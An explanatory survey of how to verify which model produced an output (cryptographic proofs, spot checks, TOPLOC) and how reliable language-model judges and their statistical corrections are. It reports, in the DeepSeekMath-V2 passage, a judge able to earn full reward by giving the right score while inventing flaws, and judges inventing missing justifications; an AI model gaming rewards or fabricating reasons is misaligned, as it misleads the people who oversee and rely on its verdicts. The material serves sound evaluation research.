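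The table shows what Solberg measured on three open models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so an increase is a loss.

| Model | Time to prove 4,096 tokens | Increase in perplexity | Most likely next token unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s | 8.3% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 121.8 s | 6.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.7 s | 1.9% | 88.7% |

The last two columns compare the whole-number version with the standard 16-bit one. Both Qwen3 models lost less than two percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But at more than one position in ten, the whole-number version would choose a different next token from the model its developer released. A provider who advertises the released model but proves runs of the whole-number version should publish these differences, because the argument doesn't cover the released model.

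Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number model and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens on a rented graphics processor (GPU). Sable needs 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM, a 2024 system that handled models of up to 13 billion parameters. Checking a proof takes 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core. The proofs are large, between 106 and 477 MiB (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte), which might suit an auditor but not someone who wants a proof with every reply.

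Solberg gives a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ in the random-oracle model. It counts 30 of the 103 bits from a puzzle that takes the prover about 2³⁰ hashes to solve, so those bits measure computing work rather than chance. The figure also assumes that the software implements the protocol correctly. The attack on GKR needs a specially built circuit, which a provider who has to prove runs of a well-known model cannot easily substitute. This is a reason for optimism, but it does not prove that such a provider could not carry out the attack.

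The verifier must also get the commitment to the model's weights from a source other than the provider. With an open model, anyone can recompute it from the published weights. The client must also see the whole input, including any instructions the provider placed before the prompt. Otherwise the argument may be sound but apply to a different input from the one the client expects.

Sable isn't suitable for secret models because it lacks zero knowledge, the property that a proof reveals nothing except that its claim is true. Each proof discloses some of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover all of them.

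Anthropic's FlashProve, as Solberg describes it, hides the weights. It proves runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, 16 billion of them used for each token, and its proofs take up about 18.8 megabytes per request. Anthropic proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, but only tested the programs that implement it. By default, each proof covers one token, following a window of up to 1,024 tokens. FlashProve doesn't check random choices of words, and it accepts a truncated reply as a complete shorter one. Solberg is comparing a rival system with his own, but these differences matter to users because two systems that both "prove inference" can prove different claims.

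### Cheaper evidence about which model ran

One alternative is trusted hardware, such as GPUs that can run a model in a protected area and sign a statement about which code they loaded. This takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof, but the client has to trust the manufacturer and the chip. That is a limitation when the provider under suspicion keeps the chip in its own building.

Anyone who has the weights can also check an answer by running the model again. For the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, this takes about two seconds, compared with 92.5 seconds to make the proof on the same GPU. An auditor who owns such a GPU may therefore prefer to repeat the run. Sable is more useful when checkers don't have that hardware or don't want to store the weights, or when many people need to check the same answer later.

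In refereed delegation, a second party repeats the run only when someone disputes the result. This requires an honest party with the weights and a computation that gives the same result every time. The TOPLOC method allows for the small differences that floating-point arithmetic causes. The provider sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values, and a verifier who has the model checks whether those values are close enough to its own. TOPLOC gives statistical evidence about the ordinary version of the model, whereas Sable gives an exact guarantee about the modified version.

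Spot checks require even less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to a record of the whole run with a Merkle tree, and the verifier opens a few randomly chosen paths through it. Anchuri, Campanelli and their co-authors tested this on ResNet-18, an image classifier, and the language model Llama-2-7B. If the provider ran a different model, most of the record will be wrong, and a few checks may be enough to detect it. An adversary who changes the record in only a few places is harder to catch. Freivalds' check and sumcheck avoid this weakness by mixing all the values together first, but in a full proof of inference this mixing adds to the prover's computation.

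### A genuine score can still be wrong

These methods apply to judges and reward models as well as to models that write answers. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical marketplace where workers submit answers, a provider's reward model scores them, and a payment service pays the workers according to their scores. The provider could use a cheaper model to save money, or reuse another answer's score, and the workers could not prove it.

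A proof that some reward model produced some score doesn't settle a dispute over which request the score belongs to. Liao and colleagues took an ordinary proof of inference and changed the details around it, such as the request it was attached to. The proof remained valid after six kinds of substitution. Their own system accepts a proof only if the score is tied to the request, the committed weights, the numerical settings and the version of the verifier, and it rejected every substitution they tried. The proof doesn't cover the conversion of text into numbers, which happens before it starts.

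The tests covered reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and inputs of 128 to 1,024 tokens. Generating the evidence took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds, and checking it took 1.94 to 5.11 seconds. This is too slow for scoring millions of answers during training, but it could work for payments and audits, where only some scores need evidence and a delay of minutes does little harm.

Liao and colleagues state that they do not claim to prove that the reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned. In the earlier example, a reward model gave 0.999 to a solution about streaming subscriptions that had the wrong total. A cryptographic proof of that run would establish, with an extremely small chance of error, that the committed model returned that score, but not that the solution was correct.

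The soundness error of a piece of evidence therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. The error may be 2⁻¹⁰³ for the claim "this model gives this schedule a score of 0.97" but 1 for the claim "this schedule has no conflicts". A prover who has one conflicting schedule that the model scores at 0.97 can prove that score honestly.

A proof of the score is still useful to someone who has measured how often the reward model is wrong, because it shows that the provider used the same model as in the measurement. The error rate has to be measured on the version of the model that the proof covers. Liao and colleagues found that their version and the original reward model agreed on which of two answers was better in 93.5% to 99% of pairs, so an error rate measured on the original may not apply to the version they prove. The proof also doesn't show that the new answers resemble the ones in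 the measurement.

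## How a language-model judge reaches a verdict and how often it is wrong

Researchers estimate how often a judge is wrong by comparing its verdicts with those of expert graders, since a proof of inference can't show this. The results depend heavily on the task and on how the user sets up the judge.

### From prompt to verdict

Suppose a user wants a judge to grade a solution to an olympiad problem on the 0-to-7-point scale that experts use. The user writes a prompt containing grading instructions, the problem and the solution. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a grade. The user's program extracts the grade, compares it with a pass mark and may combine it with grades from other runs. Choices at each stage can change the verdict on the same solution.

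A judge's verdicts depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on olympiad proofs that experts had graded. They tried three prompts that differed mainly in style and strictness, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which a judge that accepts everything gets 50%. A strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% and made models in general more likely to reject correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suspect that a judge working line by line can miss how the proof as a whole closes an apparent gap. Two prompts from a set they later developed for finding errors led the same model to opposite verdicts on 51% of the problems.

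The user can also supply a reference solution, which makes the task easier because the judge can compare two arguments. Naik and colleagues supplied none, and the smaller models they tested were up to about 10% less accurate than the frontier ones. Grayzel (2026) supplied one in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, and the best cheap models agreed with experts about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Even with a reference and a marking scheme, the grader that Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* was sometimes too harsh on correct solutions that took an unusual route. Some judges can also run code, which helps more with checking a calculation than with finding a gap in an argument.

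A judge model's written reasoning can go wrong in ways familiar from human marking. Naik and colleagues describe a judge that repeated a proof's invalid step and approved it. In another case, the judge invented a missing justification and then passed the proof as if its author had supplied that justification. One of their prompts makes use of this second tendency by telling the model to repair the proof, then mark it incorrect if the repair was more than trivial.

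Longer reasoning helps some models much more than others. Grayzel found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, agreed with experts on 72% of proofs at its lowest reasoning setting and 84% at its highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about four times as much at its high setting as at its default, but agreed with experts on 84% of proofs at both settings. Ten of its 200 verdicts differed between the two settings, but the changes cancelled out.

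A judge can also give the right grade for a wrong reason. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to list the problems in a proof and then score it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The judge's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and an expert's, so it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and making up the flaw. To discourage this, they trained another model to check whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. The average quality of the judge's analyses, as rated by a model, then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before.

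The grading scale affects the result too. Grayzel's judges could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and 6 was a pass, so a proof that deserved 4 points had to get either a failing 1 or a passing 6. Even when Grayzel required passes from three judges, 45 proofs that the experts had failed still passed, and the experts had given 32 of those a 4 or a 5. The pass mark also differs between studies. Naik and colleagues counted only proofs with 7 points as correct in their main results, so a proof with 6 points would pass in Grayzel's study but not in theirs.

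Even with all these settings fixed, the verdict can vary, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Grayzel ran GPT-OSS-120B four times on the same 200 proofs, and its agreement with experts ranged from 82.9% to 87.5%. Some of this variation may have come from differences between the companies hosting the model. Verdicts on individual proofs are less stable than overall agreement rates. On one of Naik and colleagues' proof sets, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 76.8% of proofs.

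Users often combine several verdicts to reduce this variation. The simplest rules accept a proof if most judges pass it, or only if all of them do. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate method, in which a model writes a defence of every possible grade from 0 to 7. The same model then repeatedly rates how fair these defences are, with more of the ratings going to grades that look promising. The paper reports a grading error 14% smaller than that of an earlier automatic grader.

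A judge that picks the better of two answers, labelled A and B in the prompt, has further weaknesses. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) lists known biases towards an answer's position, longer answers and the judge's own writing. A user can test for position bias by running the judge again with the answers swapped. If the judge prefers A both times, its verdict depends on the label or the order. Biases towards length and style are harder to test for, because an edit that shortens an answer may also make it better or worse.

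### Grading proofs

IMO-GradingBench (Luong et al., 2025) contains 1,000 model-written solutions to 30 olympiad-style problems, each with an expert's grade. Models had to sort the solutions into four categories, from correct to incorrect, without a reference solution. The categories were roughly equal in size, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was right 54.0% of the time.

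The same paper reports a much better result for average scores. A grader based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a reference and a marking scheme, scored solutions from 14 public models. Its average score for each model had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the experts' average, where 1 would mean that the two sets of averages rise and fall exactly together. Each average covered 30 problems, so an overly generous grade on one problem could offset a harsh grade on another. Such a grader may be good enough for a developer who wants to know which model writes better proofs, but a student who wants to know whether one proof is right needs that single verdict to be correct.

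Grayzel's study of the benchmark used newer models, gave them a reference and had them grade proofs simply as pass or fail. Experts had passed 341 of the 1,000 proofs. The two frontier models graded only a random sample of 200, of which experts had passed 57. The rates below follow from Grayzel's published totals.

| Judge | Proofs | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accepted proofs that experts also passed |
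|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1,000 | 95.3% | 72.2% | 64.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,000 | 88.9% | 81.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000 | 81.2% | 90.4% | 81.5% |
| All three must pass | 1,000 | 77.7% | 93.2% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (default) | 200 | 94.7% | 79.7% | 65.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 93.0% | 82.5% | 67.9% |

Claude Opus 4.7 accepted more than one in six of the proofs that experts had rejected. Because most proofs in the sample were bad, these made up about a third of the proofs it accepted. Requiring three cheap judges to agree lowered this share to about one in seven on the full set, but the rule also rejected 76 of the 341 good proofs.

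These rates depend on the set of proofs as well as the judge. Grayzel ran the same three cheap judges, with the same prompt, on 435 proofs from another benchmark, ProofBench. Gemma's specificity rose from 72.2% to 91.8%, while DeepSeek's sensitivity fell from 81.2% to 60.6%. In agreement beyond chance, Gemma went from worst of the three to best and DeepSeek from best to worst, so the table above would have led someone to pick the wrong judge for ProofBench.

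Naik and colleagues measured balanced accuracies from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the models judged proofs without a reference. The smaller models lagged mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. Their false positive rate was 13.3 percentage points higher on average, while the rate at which they rejected correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. The smaller models could often find the errors when prompted differently. With a set of 12 prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found nearly all of 140 known errors, although with the strictest single prompt it found only 108. Some of these prompts also made it reject many correct proofs, up to 37.3% of them.

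Results are similar in university mathematics. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), a judge checked each proof eight times, and human annotators reviewed 600 of the results in subjects such as topology and probability. The annotators found a substantive error in 7.5% of the proofs that passed all eight checks and in 30.2% of those that passed exactly seven. If the judge accepts only proofs that pass all eight, its sensitivity is about 79% and its specificity about 93%, after weighting for how common each outcome was.

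Some of the measured error comes from disagreement among experts. Ospanov and colleagues took solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, inserted errors to match chosen grades, and had two experts mark the 48 solutions. The experts gave exactly the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time, but they still agreed with each other more than any of the 20 models agreed with them. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which covers research-level problems, graders using a scale from 0 to 3 gave the same grade in 56.2% of comparisons. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. Pass-or-fail grading is easier to agree on, and Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90.4% for mathematics competitions. Grayzel's judges agreed with experts on 80% to 88% of proofs in the full benchmark,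 which is only somewhat lower.

Research papers are harder to check, and fewer people can confirm the result. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which extends to doctoral-level mathematics, found that frontier models miss critical errors when they check proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a manuscript that GPT-6 Pro drafted and OpenAI's Codex reviewed. OSVerify, a model-based checker, then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. The case shows that several reviews by strong models can all miss a serious error in the same proof, though it was selected and favours OSVerify, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate.

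### Checking final answers

Judges do far better when they only have to compare a final answer with an answer key. A simple program can do this if both are written the same way, but it may fail to match "all real numbers except −4" with the equivalent "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)". Luong and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the answer from each solution and compare it with the key. Human graders had marked 525 answers as right and 275 as wrong. The judge accepted 517 of the right answers and rejected 274 of the wrong ones, a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 99.6%.

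That accuracy depends on having an answer key. A judge without one has to work out the answers itself, and it then marks models against its own mistakes. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that this can rank models in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and two stronger models also get those 80 right. Of the remaining 20, model X gets 5 right and model Y gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. But the judge marks a model wrong whenever it disagrees with the judge, so X loses 5 points and Y loses 15. The judge reports 95 for X and 85 for Y.

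Real models are not so neatly ordered, but the effect appears in practice. Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama-3 70B, which is 79% accurate on a broad multiple-choice exam, to rank ten leading models of 2024. Their ranking differed greatly from the true one. For code, tests usually take the place of the answer key, and a judge without tests must infer what the program should do.

Even if a judge compares the final answer with the key perfectly, it will accept a right number that the solver guessed or reached through two errors that cancel, unless it also checks the reasoning. Reading the whole argument does not always help, because judges have accepted answers without valid content. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites near-perfect scores for derivations that were demonstrably false.

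### Comparing open-ended answers

There is no answer key for whether one summary is better than another, but a judge should at least be consistent. If it prefers summary A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, no ranking of the summaries can agree with all three verdicts.

Gupta and Kumar looked for such circles in 30 documents from SummEval, a collection of summaries that people had rated. Each document had eight summaries. Four judges compared every pair of a document's summaries three times on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Eight summaries form 56 groups of three, so for each judge there were 56 groups to check for circles per document and criterion.

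On average, 0.8% to 4.1% of the groups formed a circle, depending on the judge and criterion, compared with about 25% for a judge choosing at random. But 33% to 67% of documents had at least one circle. The table shows the results for coherence.

| Judge | Groups of three that form a circle | Documents with at least one circle | Worst document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33.3% | 3.6% |
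| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 46.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50.0% | 30.4% |

Each document has 56 groups, so even if a small percentage of groups form circles, a much larger percentage of documents can contain at least one. If 0.8% of groups formed circles, spread randomly across documents, about 36% of documents would have at least one, close to the 33.3% for Llama. The same rough calculation gives about 90% for Mistral, but only half of the documents had a circle, so Mistral's contradictions are concentrated in fewer documents. In the worst one, 17 of the 56 groups formed circles, so Mistral's ranking of those summaries is of little use, although its average seems reasonable.

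Some circles probably arose because the judges had to name a winner even when summaries were nearly equal in quality. Fluency produced the highest share of documents with circles, 66.7% for Llama, and almost all of SummEval's summaries are fluent. The models are also older and mid-sized, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current frontier judges contradict themselves.

Consistency alone doesn't make a judge good. If the summaries all differed in length, a judge that always preferred the longer one would never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, but it would be useless for finding the best summary.

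### Why agreement is not correctness

Most of these studies measure how often a judge agrees with people. An expert's grade is evidence of whether a proof is correct, but it can be wrong. If the expert misses an error that the judge finds, the study counts the judge as wrong. To investigate, Grayzel had GPT-5.5 grade 40 of the proofs on which the three-judge rule and the experts disagreed, without showing it either verdict. It agreed with the experts on 22 and with the judges on 18. Many cases depended on marking conventions, such as whether a solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it. GPT-5.5 can be wrong too, so this doesn't show that the experts erred in 18 cases, but it suggests that many of the disagreements were not clear-cut.

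There may be no fact about the quality of an open-ended answer beyond what suitable readers think, and those readers often disagree. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) report in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that experts comparing two chatbot conversations gave the same verdict only 66% of the time. So a judge that agrees with one of those experts 70% of the time could be doing about as well as another expert.

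An agreement rate also does not show which way the judge errs. Dorner and colleagues define the judge's bias as the share of answers it accepts minus the share that are correct. Accepting wrong answers raises this figure, and rejecting correct ones lowers it. Agreement depends only on the total number of errors, so a judge with 90% agreement can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 10 percentage points.

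A judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model X gets 70 of 100 problems right and the judge wrongly rejects 10 of its correct answers, while model Y gets 55 right and the judge wrongly accepts 10 of its incorrect answers. The judge is right about 90 answers from each model, but it scores X at 60 and Y at 65. An agreement rate of r alone guarantees the correct order only when the models' true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 20 points at 90% agreement. Leading models are often only a few points apart, and settling a two-point gap from agreement alone would require a rate above 99%. Evaluators who have a sample with trusted labels can estimate the judge's bias and correct for it.

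Bias varied widely among Grayzel's judges. The experts passed 341 of the 1,000 proofs, while Gemma passed 508 and so overstated the pass rate by almost 17 points. DeepSeek passed 340, although 127 of its verdicts differed from the experts'. It passed 63 proofs that they had failed and failed 64 that they had passed. Because these errors nearly cancelled out, its estimate of the pass rate was excellent, but that accuracy is not evidence about any single verdict.

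A judge can also match human experts on average accuracy while disagreeing with them about individual answers and the causes of errors. In *GTBench* (2026), a judge and human experts graded answers to graduate-level questions in graph theory. The judge put GPT-5's overall accuracy at 82%, and the experts put it at 81%. But on individual answers from the models tested, agreement between the judge and each expert was mostly moderate, with coefficients between 0.48 and 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On one topic, the experts attributed most errors to false statements, while the judge attributed them to the choice of algorithm.

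### Where judges are useful

Judges can assess claims that nobody knows how to formalise. The ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues collected include ratings of summaries, of the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and of the emotional support that chatbots give to queer teenagers. Asking people for such assessments is slow and expensive.

Calderon and colleagues also propose a test for when a judge can replace human annotators. They leave out one annotator at a time and compare both that person's labels and the judge's with those of the remaining annotators. The judge passes if it does better than at least half of the annotators, with some allowance in its favour because people cost more. The best commercial models of the time, such as GPT-4o, passed on eight of the ten datasets. Because of the allowance, a judge can pass without being a better annotator than the people it would replace.

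Judges also come close to experts on some mathematical tasks. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) used an automatic grader to score two systems on olympiad proofs, and experts who graded the same proofs blind gave scores highly consistent with the grader's. Shao and colleagues had DeepSeekMath-V2 revise its proofs using repeated checks by the same model. Experts then gave its best proofs for the 2024 Putnam competition 118 points out of 120. This score depends on both the generator and the checks, but it would be hard to explain if the checks were no better than guessing.

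Judges' low cost makes them attractive even when experts are more accurate. At the prices Grayzel paid in May 2026, grading 1,000 proofs would cost about $1.60 with GPT-OSS-120B and $162 with Claude Opus 4.7. Developers can therefore grade every draft while building a system, which few research groups could pay experts to do. Luong and colleagues use their automatic grader in this way to compare models, but they based their main results on expert grades and recommend human checking when an individual grade has to be right.

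## Statistical guarantees for a judge's verdicts

An evaluator who has trusted labels for a few hundred answers, called a calibration set, can measure a judge's errors and account for them when the judge grades thousands more. The calibration set can support a corrected average grade, a limit on the chance of approving a bad system, or a limit on the error rate among the judge's most confident verdicts. These guarantees apply to groups of answers and depend on the new answers resembling the labelled ones.

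### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 30% of a model's answers. Its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.80, so it accepts nine in ten correct answers and two in ten wrong ones. The pass rate combines the two:

raw pass rate = sensitivity × true accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true accuracy).

Solving for the true accuracy gives

true accuracy = (raw pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

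Here that is 0.10/0.70, or about 14%. A count of 1,000 answers confirms this. If 143 are correct, the judge passes 129 of them and 171 of the 857 wrong ones, for a total of 300, so more than half of the answers it passes are wrong.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2026) applies it to judges and points out that the raw rate can be too high or too low. With the error rates above, it is too high for models that are right less than two-thirds of the time and too low for better ones. A model with 90% accuracy would score 83%. The judge also makes models look more alike, since true accuracies of 40% and 50% would show up as 48% and 55%.

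The formula gives noisy estimates when the judge is only a little better than guessing. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.1, the evaluator divides by 0.1, so a chance fluctuation of one percentage point in the pass rate moves the corrected figure by ten points.

### How precise the corrected figure is

The evaluator never knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, because they come from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues therefore build a confidence interval that allows for chance in the calibration set as well as in the test set. Write p for the raw pass rate on n test answers and θ for the corrected accuracy. Let q₁ be the sensitivity, measured on m₁ correct answers, and q₀ the specificity, measured on m₀ wrong ones. The variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

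[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this on either side, apart from small adjustments for small samples.

For the judge above, with 1,000 test answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the corrected accuracy is 14%, give or take about 10 points. An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would have reported 30%, give or take 3 points, a range that looks far more precise but excludes the right value. Even with unlimited test answers, the corrected estimate's margin would still be nearly 10 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 labels used to measure specificity.

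Dividing the labels differently helps more. Most answers in this example are wrong, so an error in the measured specificity distorts the estimate more than an error in the measured sensitivity. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for the division, which here assigns about 153 of the 200 labels to wrong answers and 47 to correct ones. This reduces the margin to about 9 points. The rule depends on the judge's error rates, so in practice the evaluator has to label a small pilot sample first to estimate them.

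In simulations of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, these intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never did, except when the true accuracy was near the value at which the judge's false passes and false failures cancel out. Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They had GPT-4.1-mini predict the votes and used a tenth of the real votes for calibration. For the six models, the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

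An evaluator who already has the human labels might get a better estimate by averaging them and leaving out the judge. Lee and colleagues show that, for large samples and a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, the corrected estimate can beat a plain average of the same number of human labels only if both rates exceed about 85%. At 90%, it does so only for models whose true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. For a model that is nearly always right, averaging a modest number of human labels already gives a precise estimate.

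### A calibration set from somewhere else

Lee and colleagues state that their estimate remains unbiased under "distribution shift", when the test answers differ from the calibration answers. That is true only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets, though the share of correct answers may differ.

The Rogan–Gladen formula doesn't use the share of correct answers in the calibration set, which gives it an advantage over prediction-powered inference, the main alternative. Prediction-powered inference takes the raw pass rate and adds the average gap between the trusted labels and the judge's verdicts on the calibration set. Suppose 40% of the calibration answers are correct, so the judge passes 48% of them and the gap is −8 points. For the earlier test set, prediction-powered inference then gives 30 − 8 = 22%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the true accuracy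 of 14%.

But a judge's error rates change from one set of answers to another. Gemma's specificity, for example, was 72.2% on Grayzel's first collection of proofs and 91.8% on the second. Suppose an evaluator calibrates Gemma on the first collection and then grades proofs like those in the second, of which 30% are correct. If its sensitivity stays at 95.3%, Gemma passes about 34%, close to the true 30%. Correcting this figure with the specificity from the first collection gives about 10%, so an outdated correction can make the estimate less accurate.

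Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, which would help if length affects those rates. Drawing the calibration set at random from the test answers is safer, because both methods then use a sample of the answers the claim is about, and the evaluator doesn't have to guess which features of an answer affect the judge.

### Limiting the chance of approving a bad system

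Some decisions need only a yes or no. For example, a company might release a chatbot if it gives unacceptable replies less than 10% of the time. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a hypothesis test. The test assumes that the failure rate is at or above the limit α, and certifies the system only if the judge's verdicts would be unlikely under that assumption. The tester chooses in advance how often a system at the limit may pass by luck, commonly 5%.

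Let t be the share of failures that the judge flags, which is its specificity, and f the share of acceptable replies that it flags by mistake, which is 1 minus its sensitivity. If the system fails exactly at the limit, the judge will flag on average

α′ = f + (t − f)α

of its replies. With α = 10%, t = 90% and f = 5%, that is 13.5%. The test certifies the system only if the judge flags fewer replies than

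α′ − 1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/n + α² t(1 − t)/m_bad + (1 − α)² f(1 − f)/m_good ],

where n is the number of replies the judge grades, and m_bad and m_good are the numbers of failures and acceptable replies among the human labels. The factor 1.645 corresponds to the 5% chance. The last two terms under the root allow for error in the estimates of t and f, so fewer labels make the test stricter.

Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate is 5%. The company has 200 human labels, which include 10 failures, and the judge grades another 10,000 replies. The cutoff is then about 10.6%, and the judge will flag about 9.3% of the replies on average, so the chatbot has about a 79% chance of approval. A test using only the 200 human labels would approve it about 84% of the time. If the judge's false alarm rate were 1% instead of 5%, the chance of approval would rise to about 98%. When failures are rare, false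 alarms on the many acceptable replies can easily obscure them, and then even 10,000 verdicts add little to the human labels.

Feng and colleagues give the exact condition under which the judge helps, so a tester can check whether a judge is good enough before relying on it. They tried the test on small models that detect toxic comments and on the safety of replies from an older chatbot. All the procedures they compared kept the chance of wrongly certifying a system near the chosen 5%. Prediction-powered inference usually approved more of the good systems, but they still prefer their own method because it separately estimates the judge's two error rates, which show what is wrong with a poor judge. No practical method did as well as a hypothetical test that used the exact error rates.

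According to the paper's abstract, the test controls the risk for finite samples, but the theorem only bounds the risk by the chosen 5% plus a remainder that shrinks as the samples grow. That remainder could matter when there are only a handful of labelled failures, and Feng and colleagues suggest exact binomial bounds for such cases. They also warn against choosing the judge with the same labels used to calibrate it.

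Like a soundness error, the 5% limits how often a bad system passes. It doesn't mean a certified system has a 95% chance of being good.

### Conformal prediction

A corrected average or a certified system says little about a single answer. Conformal prediction comes closer by attaching a range to each prediction. Suppose a judge grades proofs from 0 to 7 and the evaluator has 99 proofs with trusted grades. The procedure is:

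1. For each of the 99 proofs, record how far the judge's grade is from the trusted one.
2. Sort these errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 2 points.
3. For a new proof, report the judge's grade plus or minus 2. If the judge gives a 4, report "2 to 6".

The range contains the trusted grade at least 90% of the time, however poor the judge is. This requires only exchangeability, meaning that the new proof comes from the same source as the other 99, in no special order. The judge's error on the new proof is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 90%, and ties can only raise that probability. A poor judge makes the ranges wide. If the 90th smallest error were 7 points, every range would be "0 to 7", which always contains the trusted grade but gives no information about it.

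Like a judge's measured error rate, the 90% is an average over proofs. If one proof in ten is in combinatorics, the 90% could still hold with the range wrong for all of those and right for all the others. The evaluator could calibrate each subject separately with enough labels, but there will always be finer divisions, and a single proof belongs to many of them.

The 90% is also an average over calibration sets. For any particular calibration set of 99 proofs, the actual rate may be higher or lower, with a standard deviation of about three points. The 90% applies to all new proofs taken together, so the ranges may be wrong more often within a subgroup, such as the proofs the judge graded 7.

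### Letting the judge abstain

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) addresses the last two problems with a guarantee about the verdicts that users will act on. Its judge compares two answers and gives a verdict and a confidence. If the confidence is below a threshold, the judge abstains or passes the question to a stronger model. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the judge disagrees with people at most a fraction α of the time among accepted verdicts.

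Finding the threshold takes a calibration set with human preferences:

1. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999.
2. Count the calibration verdicts that pass it and how many of them disagree with people.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement, using the exact binomial formula at confidence 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is at most α, lower the threshold slightly and repeat. Otherwise stop, and use the last threshold that passed.

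For example, if 300 verdicts pass a threshold and 20 of them disagree with people, the observed rate is 6.7%. With δ = 10%, the upper bound is about 9%, so the threshold meets a target of 10% but not one of 8%, even though the observed rate is below both.

That margin makes the method much more likely to reach its target. Jung and colleagues tested judges on summaries of online posts, with 500 calibration pairs, δ = 10% and a target of 90% agreement, over 1,000 random divisions of the data. Their method accepted 55.7% of verdicts on average and reached the target in 90.8% of runs, in line with the promised 90%. A simpler method, which chose the threshold by GPT-4's observed disagreement without a margin, accepted 57.7% of verdicts but reached the target in only 47.5% of runs. GPT-4 did not reach the target in any run when it judged every case without abstaining.

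The number of accepted verdicts depends on how well the confidence score separates good verdicts from bad ones. A judge's own stated confidence was much too high. Jung and colleagues instead showed the judge a few examples of one person's preferences and asked it to predict that person's choice. They repeated this for several people and averaged the predictions to get a confidence score, which is low when the simulated people disagree. This method roughly halved GPT-4's calibration error. Real people also disagreed more about the pairs on which the judges abstained, so the judges seem to have abstained for a sensible reason.

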